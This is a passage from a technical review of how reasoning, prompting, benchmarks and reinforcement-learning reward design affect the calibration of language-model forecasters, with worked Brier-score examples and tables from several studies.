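Multiplying in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, so the agent has to merge or drop facts that share a cause. This rule helps prevent a common cause of overconfidence. Starting from 50%, one piece of evidence that doubles the odds gives 67%. If the agent doubles the odds for each of three news reports about the same event, the forecast rises to 89%, although the evidence is no stronger. An agent that reasons freely can make the same mistake without anyone noticing, and a longer search gives it more reports to double-count.

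Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an agent that searched and reasoned freely. Both used GPT-5.4 to forecast 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. AuditForecast had the better Brier score at low, medium and high effort. The free agent's score was much worse at low effort than at the higher levels, while AuditForecast's changed relatively little. The free agent ran far more searches at medium and high effort, but these did not make up for its less structured procedure.

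These results are Brier scores, which Cao and colleagues do not split into calibration and discrimination at each effort level. By the rule for sample sizes given earlier, a sample of 90 questions is only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 in Brier score when the forecasts are 15 points apart. In a larger comparison at medium effort, AuditForecast again scored better than the free agent, with a Brier score of 0.1225 against 0.1342 on Polymarket and 0.0870 against 0.1028 on Kalshi, another prediction market. That evaluation covered 831 questions across both markets and a third benchmark.

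A test of the individual steps is less convincing. The Brier score rose from 0.0764 to 0.0824 when the agent skipped the check for independent evidence, and to 0.0815 when it combined the evidence in prose instead of by multiplication. Both scores are worse, as expected, but the test used only 37 questions, far too few to establish differences of about 0.005.

Because AuditForecast records each multiplier, Cao and colleagues could also examine where the reasoning went wrong. They gave another language model forecasts about share prices, along with the outcomes, and had it review the multipliers. It rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and 66% as suitable in size. GPT-5.4 overstated the importance of a fact much more often than it understated it. Hindsight may have affected the review, but the pattern fits the idea that a model can become overconfident by giving too much weight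 to each fact it discusses.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

Before models had an effort setting, researchers tried to make them deliberate by changing the prompt. *Automated Oracle*, a survey of forecasting systems by the blogger accelxr, summarises the largest test. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, some included worked examples, and some told the model to act as an expert forecaster. None of the prompts improved accuracy significantly over a minimal prompt after a correction for the number of comparisons.

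Prompts that asked how often an event happens in similar cases showed small benefits. Two prompts with more elaborate instructions made all four models less accurate. One told the model to update its probability by Bayes' rule, and the other told it to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and choose one. accelxr suggests that a model given such instructions writes text that resembles Bayesian updating without doing the calculation. That would explain why AuditForecast, which does the multiplication mechanically, could succeed where a prompt asking for it fails. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

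The lack of a significant improvement does not rule out a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 in Brier score. By the same sample-size rule, the smallest detectable difference with 100 questions is about 0.037 for a single comparison, and correcting for dozens of comparisons raises that threshold. The result also concerns accuracy, so it does not show whether some of the prompts improved calibration.

One change of wording did have a clear effect on ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, both with access to news search, for a range either with or without the instruction that it should be a 90% range. The instruction raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68.2% to 75.3% and Opus 4.6's from 67.0% to 73.6%. Their interval scores also improved by about a third. A range with no stated confidence level cannot strictly be overconfident, because there is no stated level to compare its coverage with.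 But adding those few words to the prompt raised coverage by about seven points, as much as moving Opus 4.5 from low to high effort did.

Even with the instruction, both models' coverage was about 15 points below the requested level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three models widened their ranges as the target rose, but not by enough, and coverage fell furthest below the target at the highest levels.

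## Comparisons between reasoning models and others

Benchmarks usually compare different models, some of which reason at length, instead of running one model in several ways. Their rankings are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison within one model. Two benchmarks from late 2025, both built on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, even suggest opposite effects.

### KalshiBench and the claim that reasoning harms calibration

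Nel concludes from KalshiBench that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But Nel compared five models from five companies, and did not test the same model with reasoning on and off.

The test used 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025. All five models were prompted to write out their reasoning before giving a yes-or-no answer and a number, so the test had no comparison group without reasoning. The models differed in how much they wrote. GPT-5.2, at its extra-high effort setting, produced about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), or nearly 7,000 per question, while Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 138,000, or fewer than 500 per question.

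Claude had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.120, and GPT-5.2 the highest, at 0.395. The other three models fell between 0.284 and 0.298. Accuracy varied much less, from 64.3% to 69.3%. Nel suggests that a model with a long chain of thought may produce arguments for its first guess, which would raise its confidence without improving its answer.

That mechanism is plausible, but GPT-5.2's scores look wrong for a different reason. Its yes-or-no answers were right 65.3% of the time, so claiming 100% certainty for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.347. Nel reports a worse score, 0.433, even though the model's average confidence was only about 80%. To score that badly, GPT-5.2 would have had to be far more certain when it was wrong than when it was right, but by Nel's figures it was slightly less certain when wrong, with an average confidence of 76.9%.

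### A confidence number with two meanings

The likely cause is the ambiguity in the KalshiBench prompt described earlier. Nel scored every number as the probability of "yes", but several figures in the published tables suggest that GPT-5.2 usually gave its confidence in its own answer. Only the individual responses could confirm this.

GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but gave a number below 50% on only one of the 300. If the number is the probability that the event happens, as Nel reads it, then GPT-5.2 answered "no" at least 230 times while giving the event a probability of 50% or more. Events also happened less often when GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90 or more (34%) than when it gave one in the fifties (43%), which makes sense if most of the high numbers expressed confidence in "no".

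The reported ECE follows directly from this reading. GPT-5.2's average number was 0.798, and 40.3% of the events happened. Its average number was higher than the observed frequency in every bin, so the ECE is simply the difference between the two overall averages:

0.798 − 0.403 = 0.395

This matches the published figure. The calculation doesn't use the model's yes-or-no answers, so the ECE would have been the same if they had all been right.

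Nel's tables also give conflicting figures for GPT-5.2's most confident forecasts. One reports an accuracy of 33.7% for numbers of 90 and above, and another an error rate of 27.7%, or an accuracy of 72.3%. The first figure is the share of those questions that resolved "yes". The second appears to be the share on which the model's actual answer matched the outcome.

The same check works for the other models. If the number is the probability of "yes", a number above 50% implies "yes" and a number below 50% implies "no". These implied answers should then be about as accurate as the answers the model gave.

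| Model | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Accuracy implied by the numbers | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 66.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 51.5% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 51.0% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 45.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 40.7% | 65.3% |

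Claude's numbers nearly agree with its answers, so it seems to have followed the instruction as Nel meant it. Qwen3, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek probably interpreted the instruction one way on some questions and the other way on the rest. ECE is lowest for the model whose numbers agree best with its answers and highest for the one whose numbers agree worst. The KalshiBench ranking therefore largely measures how each model understood the prompt.

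Nel posted the paper on 17 December 2025, and it was still in its first version at the end of January 2026. There seems to be no published reply or correction.

### What remains after the correction

Overconfidence remains. Nel separately reports each model's average confidence. The published bins reproduce these averages if a number below 50% counts as confidence in the opposite outcome, so that 20% becomes 80%. Calculated this way, the average is the same under either meaning of the numbers, provided that the model is at least 50% confident in the answer it gives. Comparing average confidence with the accuracy of the answers therefore avoids most of the ambiguity.

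| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

With 300 questions, each gap has a standard error of nearly three points. Claude's gap could be due to chance, but the other four are too large. A corrected ECE can't be smaller than the gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall average but not in the ECE. GPT-5.2's corrected ECE would therefore be at least 0.15, which is still poor. Its corrected Brier score, estimated from the bins and from its average confidence on wrong answers, would be about 0.25 instead of 0.433. Claude's would be about 0.22, and always forecasting the base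 rate would score 0.24.

The corrected order still gives Nel's claim some support, because Claude and DeepSeek, the two models that Nel doesn't describe as reasoning-enhanced, have the smallest gaps. But the five models come from five different companies, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning is the cause. Among the other three models, the gap did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of text generated. GPT-5.2 used more than three times as many tokens as Qwen3 or Kimi-K2, but its gap lies between theirs, and the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance.

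A second test of GPT-5.2 on Kalshi questions also casts doubt on its original score. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models for probabilities on 150 markets, at five points in each market's life, and compared their Brier scores with the market's. Without web search, GPT-5.2's score was 39% worse than the market's and Claude Opus 4.5's was 59% worse. With search, Claude did better than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's original score of 0.433 would be 39% worse than the market's only if the market scored 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The two tests used different questions, and *TimeSeek* does not report calibration separately, but its results suggest that GPT-5.2 is not an exceptionally bad forecaster.

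### When the more accurate model looks better calibrated

Even the corrected gaps reflect both confidence and accuracy. If a model always states confidence q and is right a smaller share a of the time, its ECE is q − a, which falls if the model is less confident or right more often. GPT-5.2's gap is 10.3 points larger than Claude's, with 6.3 points coming from higher confidence and 4.0 from lower accuracy.

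*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters when researchers compare models that think before answering with models that don't. The study used two families of open models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, in different reasoning modes. The questions came from knowledge and reasoning tests and did not involve forecasting.

One of Yang and colleagues' adjustments reweights the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its overall accuracy matches the other model's. Another keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. For confidence the models stated in words, the first reversed up to 60% of the rankings and the second up to 50%. They conclude that part of the apparent calibration benefit of thinking comes from giving more correct answers.

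These adjustments can make a model look miscalibrated even when a user can trust its stated probabilities. Suppose one model always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, while another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60% makes it appear overconfident by 20 points and rank below the second. A reversed ranking therefore shows that the original advantage depended on accuracy, which a user may reasonably want to count. It does not show that the advantage was an illusion.

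### Prophet Arena

Reasoning models generally do better in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. It covers 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" contains a separate yes-or-no market for each possible winner. The models state the probability that each market will resolve "yes", which avoids the ambiguity in KalshiBench. All the models receive the same news sources and current market prices, so differences in search skill cannot affect the ranking.

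The full results cover 23 entries, some of which are the same model with different settings. The table gives a selection, ordered by ECE.

| Entry | Marked as reasoning | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 0.030 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | Yes | 0.036 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5, high effort | Yes | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.043 | 0.189 |
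| Kimi-K2 | No | 0.048 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.053 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.061 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | Yes | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Market price | – | 0.069 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | No | 0.073 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 0.118 | 0.234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.165 | 0.303 |

The 13 entries marked as reasoning have a median ECE of 0.046 and a median Brier score of 0.193, compared with 0.064 and 0.206 for the ten others. Yet both the best-calibrated entry, o3, and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. Yang and colleagues find that these two models' reliability diagrams are similar in the middle of the range but differ at the extremes, where o3 is almost always right when it gives a probability below 10% or above 90%.

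### Comparing the models with the market

Eighteen of the 23 entries had a lower ECE than the market price, but only GPT-5 at high effort had a noticeably lower Brier score, by 0.003, which is within the margin of error. The market was therefore one of the most accurate forecasters but one of the less well calibrated.

The models saw the market's prices before forecasting, so this result doesn't show that they are better calibrated than the market on their own. When Yang and colleagues varied the prompts' contents on a sample of 100 events, the models' average Brier score was only slightly worse with prices alone than with both prices and news, and it was worst with neither. Much of the ranking thus measures how well a model adjusts a good forecast it has already seen.

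Most models adjusted the market price by making it less extreme. When the market gave a very high probability to an event that did happen, Llama 4 Scout in particular rarely gave one as high. If some prices are too extreme, this adjustment lowers the ECE even when the model has no information that traders lack. But too large an adjustment would make the forecasts underconfident, and Llama 4 Scout's Brier score of 0.219 was far worse than the market's.

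The two measures also weight events differently. The Brier score is averaged within each event and then across events, so every event counts equally. The ECE pools all 72,136 markets, about 53 per event, so events with many possible outcomes have much more influence. As the conclave example showed, long lists of unlikely outcomes make it easier to get a low ECE. The ECE figures are therefore not comparable with those from KalshiBench, which used one market per question and withheld the prices. KalshiBench's smaller sample also adds more chance error to its figures.

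Timing also affects the comparison with the market. The strongest models forecast better than the market well before an event, but the market did better as the event approached because traders reacted to news faster. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made within three hours of resolution, and a different cutoff could change the market's rank.

### Why the ranking does not isolate reasoning

Prophet Arena includes two models at different reasoning settings, which allows a fairer test than the rest of the table. Turning reasoning on for Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its ECE from 0.073 to 0.067 and its Brier score from 0.203 to 0.197. Raising GPT-5 from minimal to high effort improved its Brier score by 0.004 but worsened its ECE by 0.006. Each Brier score has a 95% margin of error of 0.006 or 0.007, and no margins are given for ECE. Neither pair gives good evidence that reasoning changes calibration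 in this setting, where all versions start from the same market price.

The differences between families are much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on has a higher ECE than GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2, which do not reason. Comparing only those three models would suggest that reasoning harms calibration, while comparing o3 with GPT-4o, which has an ECE of 0.058, would suggest that it helps. These models also differ in other ways, including age. The group without reasoning includes older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a newer model may forecast better because it has learned more recent facts.

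It is also uncertain which models should count as reasoning models. Prophet Arena labels GPT-5 at minimal effort a reasoning model, although that setting leaves little room for reasoning. It lists Kimi-K2 as a model without reasoning, while Nel describes Kimi-K2 as reasoning-enhanced, though the two benchmarks may have used different versions. In KalshiBench, the prompt required even the models classed as non-reasoning to reason in writing.

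The ECE rankings depend heavily on which events the test includes. On the 100-event sample, Grok 4's ECE was 0.117, nearly three times its value on the full set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning improved from 0.067 on the full set to 0.036. This reversed the order of the two models, even though the prompt was the standard one. The Brier rankings were steadier. When Yang and colleagues reduced the share of sports events to half and then to a quarter, the five models they tested kept the same order. They did not report whether the ECE order also held.

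Yang and colleagues also had a language model grade the quality of the reasoning behind forecasts by five models, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 scored 3.88, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.57, Grok 4 3.48, Claude Sonnet 4 3.41 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68. The models ranked differently on calibration over the full set, where Claude had the lowest ECE of the five and Gemini the highest. Human raters broadly agreed with the automatic grades on 170 forecasts, but five models are too few to establish that good reasoning and good calibration are unrelated.

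The sharpest contrast within a family is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason, yet R1's ECE is nearly three times as high, at 0.165 against 0.061. Its Brier score is also much worse, a difference larger than the margins of error. R1 differs from V3 both in its later training and in how much it writes before answering, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training.

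## How training shapes the confidence a model states after reasoning

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 could become overconfident for two reasons. Each step in a chain of thought builds on earlier ones, so the model can accumulate support for a wrong first idea. The usual training for reasoning models also rewards correct answers regardless of the confidence stated with them. There is little evidence that long reasoning inflates confidence by itself, but several experiments show that the choice of reward strongly affects stated confidence.

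### The commitment model

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes reasoning in three stages. The model first settles on a hypothesis, in practice through the opening words of its reasoning. It then writes the rest one token at a time, each depending on the question, the hypothesis and everything written so far. Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence based on the whole text.

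The text a model writes after forming a hypothesis depends on that hypothesis, so it tends to agree with it. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that this agreement and the model's stated confidence both grow as the text gets longer. Accuracy stays the same, because it depends only on whether the first hypothesis was right. If that hypothesis is right on 60% of questions and reasoning raises average confidence from 60% to 90%, a calibrated model becomes overconfident by 30 percentage points.

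Hiremath and Hiremath predict that ECE will fall at first, as a little reasoning corrects careless mistakes, and then rise as the model commits to its remaining errors. Their commitment model doesn't explain the early corrections, because it assumes that a language model never changes its hypothesis. They acknowledge that real models sometimes change hypotheses partway through.

Forecasting experiments support only half of this account. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a model to answer without reasoning, it usually gave the same answer as after reasoning, but its stated confidence was no lower.

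### A test on 47 trick questions

Hiremath and Hiremath tested their prediction mainly on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. They used four prompts to request different amounts of reasoning, from none to trying several approaches and checking the result.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
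|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The reported ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, although the theory predicts a rise. These values cannot be correct if the other columns are. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it should be at least 0.245 with heavy reasoning.

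If the accuracies and gaps are correct, the model's average confidence was already 95% without reasoning and 98% to 99% with it. Confidence had little room to rise, so improved accuracy halved overconfidence between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, which is the opposite of what the commitment model predicts.

Only 574 of the 1,368 responses contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence. The model may have been more likely to omit a number when it was unsure, which would make the remaining answers look more overconfident. The researchers tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. In one case that fits their account, the small model gave the same wrong answer to a logic question with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. The commitment model is plausible, but this test doesn't support its main prediction.

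### Why a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the text of the better attempts more likely. In the most common version, a correct answer gets a score of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, its expected reward is

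p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The expected reward does not depend on the stated confidence q. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average whether the model claims to be 60% or 100% sure. A guess with a 5% chance earns 0.05 on average, more than the 0 for "I don't know". The reward therefore encourages guessing and gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. It doesn't directly favour high confidence either, so overconfidence must have some other source. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that it comes partly from training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer confident, coherent answers.

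In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so a well-calibrated model should often be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions about facts, science, mathematics and common sense.

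| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. After training, the ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be for a model that always claims to be certain and is wrong 37% of the time. The AUROC was 0.50, so stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE got worse.

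### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

reward = c − (q − c)²

The expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

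The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score every time by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss causes the same problem, because log loss has no upper limit. If a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.30 for giving that answer with 20% confidence, but 0 for giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

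Log loss is safe to train on when a model only states the probability of a given event, because the model can't lower its loss by choosing a clearly wrong answer and giving it a low probability. *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, describes a forecaster trained on log loss and tested on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, adding the Brier term cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Both trained versions reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone does not explain the improvement. The version trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which may have helped.

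The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where ECE was still 0.21. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to judge the right-or-wrong model's answers. It did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. Correcting the confidence afterwards can therefore achieve much of what the better reward does, though it requires a second model.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

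In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. At first the model has seen only the question, so it can estimate only how likely it is to answer correctly. After answering, it can also take its working and answer into account.

The model states one confidence before reasoning and another after, and each is trained towards a different target. If the model gets six of eight attempts at a question right, the target before reasoning is 75% on all eight attempts. The target after reasoning is 100% on the six right attempts and 0% on the two wrong ones. The reward penalizes the squared distance from each target and includes the usual bonus for a correct answer.

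Finlay and colleagues began by training only the confidence stated before reasoning, for 400 of the 500 training steps on a 7B model and for 100 steps on a 30B model. They did this because their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), trains a model on differences in reward between attempts at the same question. Those attempts all share one target for this initial confidence, so their rewards for it differ little.

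They trained on mathematics problems and tested on similar problems and three sets of general questions: GPQA (advanced science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table shows the ECE of the confidence stated after reasoning, for the 7B model and then the 30B model.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.208 / 0.137 | 0.419 / 0.248 | 0.276 / 0.298 | 0.720 / 0.887 |
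| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.789 / 0.942 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier term | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.546 / 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.296 / 0.399 |
| CALIBER with targets swapped | 0.024 / 0.087 | 0.123 / 0.143 | 0.128 / 0.256 | 0.529 / 0.536 |

The right-or-wrong reward again produced models whose stated confidence was almost always near 100%. The 7B model was wrong on 21.1% of mathematics answers and had an ECE of 0.211. CALIBER had a much lower ECE, and its mathematics accuracy was within two points of the right-or-wrong version's.

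Swapping the two targets raised ECE in all six comparisons outside mathematics, which suggests that matching each target to the information available to the model at that point helps. The evidence is weaker in mathematics, where the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped. The two versions also started training from different points, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

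A low ECE didn't always mean that a model's confidence helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues also trained a 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE in mathematics was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was only 0.508, against 0.797 for CALIBER. The model had learned to give nearly the same confidence for every question.

CALIBER also makes it possible to see how confidence changes during reasoning. After this training, reasoning on the general questions raised the 7B model's confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. The commitment model predicts a rise in both cases. The observed changes were small, and the model was still badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where it answered only 5% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.296.

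All these results concern mathematics and question answering. The target for confidence before reasoning would work less well for forecasting. A model that solves a mathematics problem on six of eight attempts has a success rate of about 75%. If it forecasts "yes" on all eight attempts, its success rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether a single event happens. Repeating the forecast provides no further information about how likely the event was.

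### Training on resolved yes-or-no questions

Forecasting models can learn from questions that have already resolved, but each outcome is a noisy signal. A sensible forecast of 80% looks bad whenever the event fails to happen, so stating honest probabilities is the best strategy only on average over many questions. Lee and colleagues point out that a model can also earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalize whatever happened.

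Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14B reasoning model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and, in later runs, about 100,000 more software-generated questions. The model read news headlines, reasoned and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw each question only once, in date order. The researchers tested it on 1,265 later questions and removed those whose headlines seemed to reveal the outcome.

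| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.089 | 0.215 |
| After training with modified GRPO | 0.054 | 0.192 |
| After training with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.062 | 0.190 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| Polymarket price | 0.043 | 0.151 |

ReMax is another reinforcement learning method. The modified GRPO result is the better before-and-after comparison, because the ReMax result also includes the effect of combining forecasts. Training appears to have removed more than a third of the calibration error. Some of the remaining 0.054 is probably due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of nearly 0.03 on this many questions.

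Most of the improvement in Brier score probably came from better discrimination. If the calibration gaps were similar across the bins, the squared calibration error fell from about 0.008 to about 0.003, which accounts for about 0.005 of the 0.023 improvement.

Standard GRPO made the model overconfident even though the reward was the Brier score. GRPO normally subtracts the average reward for a question from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. This division removes information about how large the penalty for a confident error was.

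For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes one forecast of 90% and another of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. On average, the 100% forecast is worse by 0.01:

0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.19 = −0.01

With only two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the rewards into +1 and −1, a difference of 2. The 100% forecast now comes out ahead:

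0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6

Training would therefore push the model towards 100%, even though 90% is the honest forecast. Turtel and colleagues found that the model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. In one case, it wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were in those two tenths. Finlay and colleagues also left out the division when they trained CALIBER.

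This training teaches a model only how to turn evidence into a probability. *FutureWorld* (2026) notes that the model in Turtel and colleagues' experiment received its information in a fixed prompt, so it did not learn to search for news.

### Training on open-ended forecasts

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster-8B to answer questions without fixed options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They used language models to generate about 52,000 training questions from news articles. For each question, OpenForecaster-8B had to give one answer and the probability that the answer was right.

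They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. The right-or-wrong reward led to such poor probabilities that the model scored worse than if it had stated 0% confidence every time. Damani and colleagues' combined reward worked better, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. This is because an honest answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown".

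Chandak and colleagues therefore added a second bonus for correct answers. The same 5% guess now earns 0.0525. The bonus does not depend on confidence, so the best strategy is still to state the guess's true probability. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved while the score for the stated probabilities did not worsen.

The researchers report a large improvement in calibration after training, on both their 302 forecasting questions and general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They show it in charts and do not give ECE values for the forecasting questions. A smaller experiment with 20,000 training questions gives some idea of its size. Accuracy on the validation questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the average score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. This score can be split in the same way as the Brier score:

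score = accuracy² − calibration error + discrimination

The higher accuracy accounts for only about 0.013 of the 0.095 gain, so the rest must have come from better calibration, better discrimination or both.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, Grok-3-Mini, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. This produced higher accuracy and nearly perfect calibration, but a slightly worse score. By the formula above, discrimination must have fallen, meaning the model's probabilities were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

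In an example from Chandak and colleagues, training lowered the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers. The question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model chose South Korea with 85% confidence because one article mentioned a 25% tariff on Samsung. After 400 training steps, it still chose South Korea, but with 60% confidence. After 800 steps, it no longer treated the article as nearly conclusive. It listed several possible countries and favoured China, also incorrectly, with 30% confidence.

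Training only on yes-or-no questions hardly improved the score on open-ended ones, and training only on open-ended questions did not help with yes-or-no questions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the final model's measured violations of this rule grew by 46% after training, although most other kinds of inconsistency shrank.

Over 40% of the questions selected for training originally contained their own answers, and training without removing the leaked answers made the model worse. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that training on uncurated questions lowered performance.

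Training on the curated questions does not guarantee calibration. Eternis trained its 8B forecaster on them, and Sarfati and colleagues still found it overconfident.

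## Drafts revised after self-critique or after reading other models' forecasts

A developer who cannot retrain an overconfident model can still have it revise its forecasts. The model can criticise its own draft, or read drafts from other copies of itself or from different models. In each case it reads some reasoning and then states a new probability, but the amount of new information it receives varies a lot.

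A model that criticises its own draft works from the same question, documents and training as before, but it can still catch a misread deadline or an arithmetic slip. It can also lower a probability that was too high, because correcting calibration doesn't require new evidence about the event. Reading drafts from other copies of the same model can add a little more, because a model's output is partly random and one copy may raise a point that another missed. But the copies share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, unless each has read different documents. Different models also differ in what they learned, so one may supply a fact that another would leave out however many drafts it wrote.

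### Self-critique on forecasting questions

Controlled tests of self-critique on real forecasts are scarce. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) reports one on armed conflicts. Llama-3.3-70B received data on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and predicted whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of a recent two-week baseline. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 65 cases (21%).

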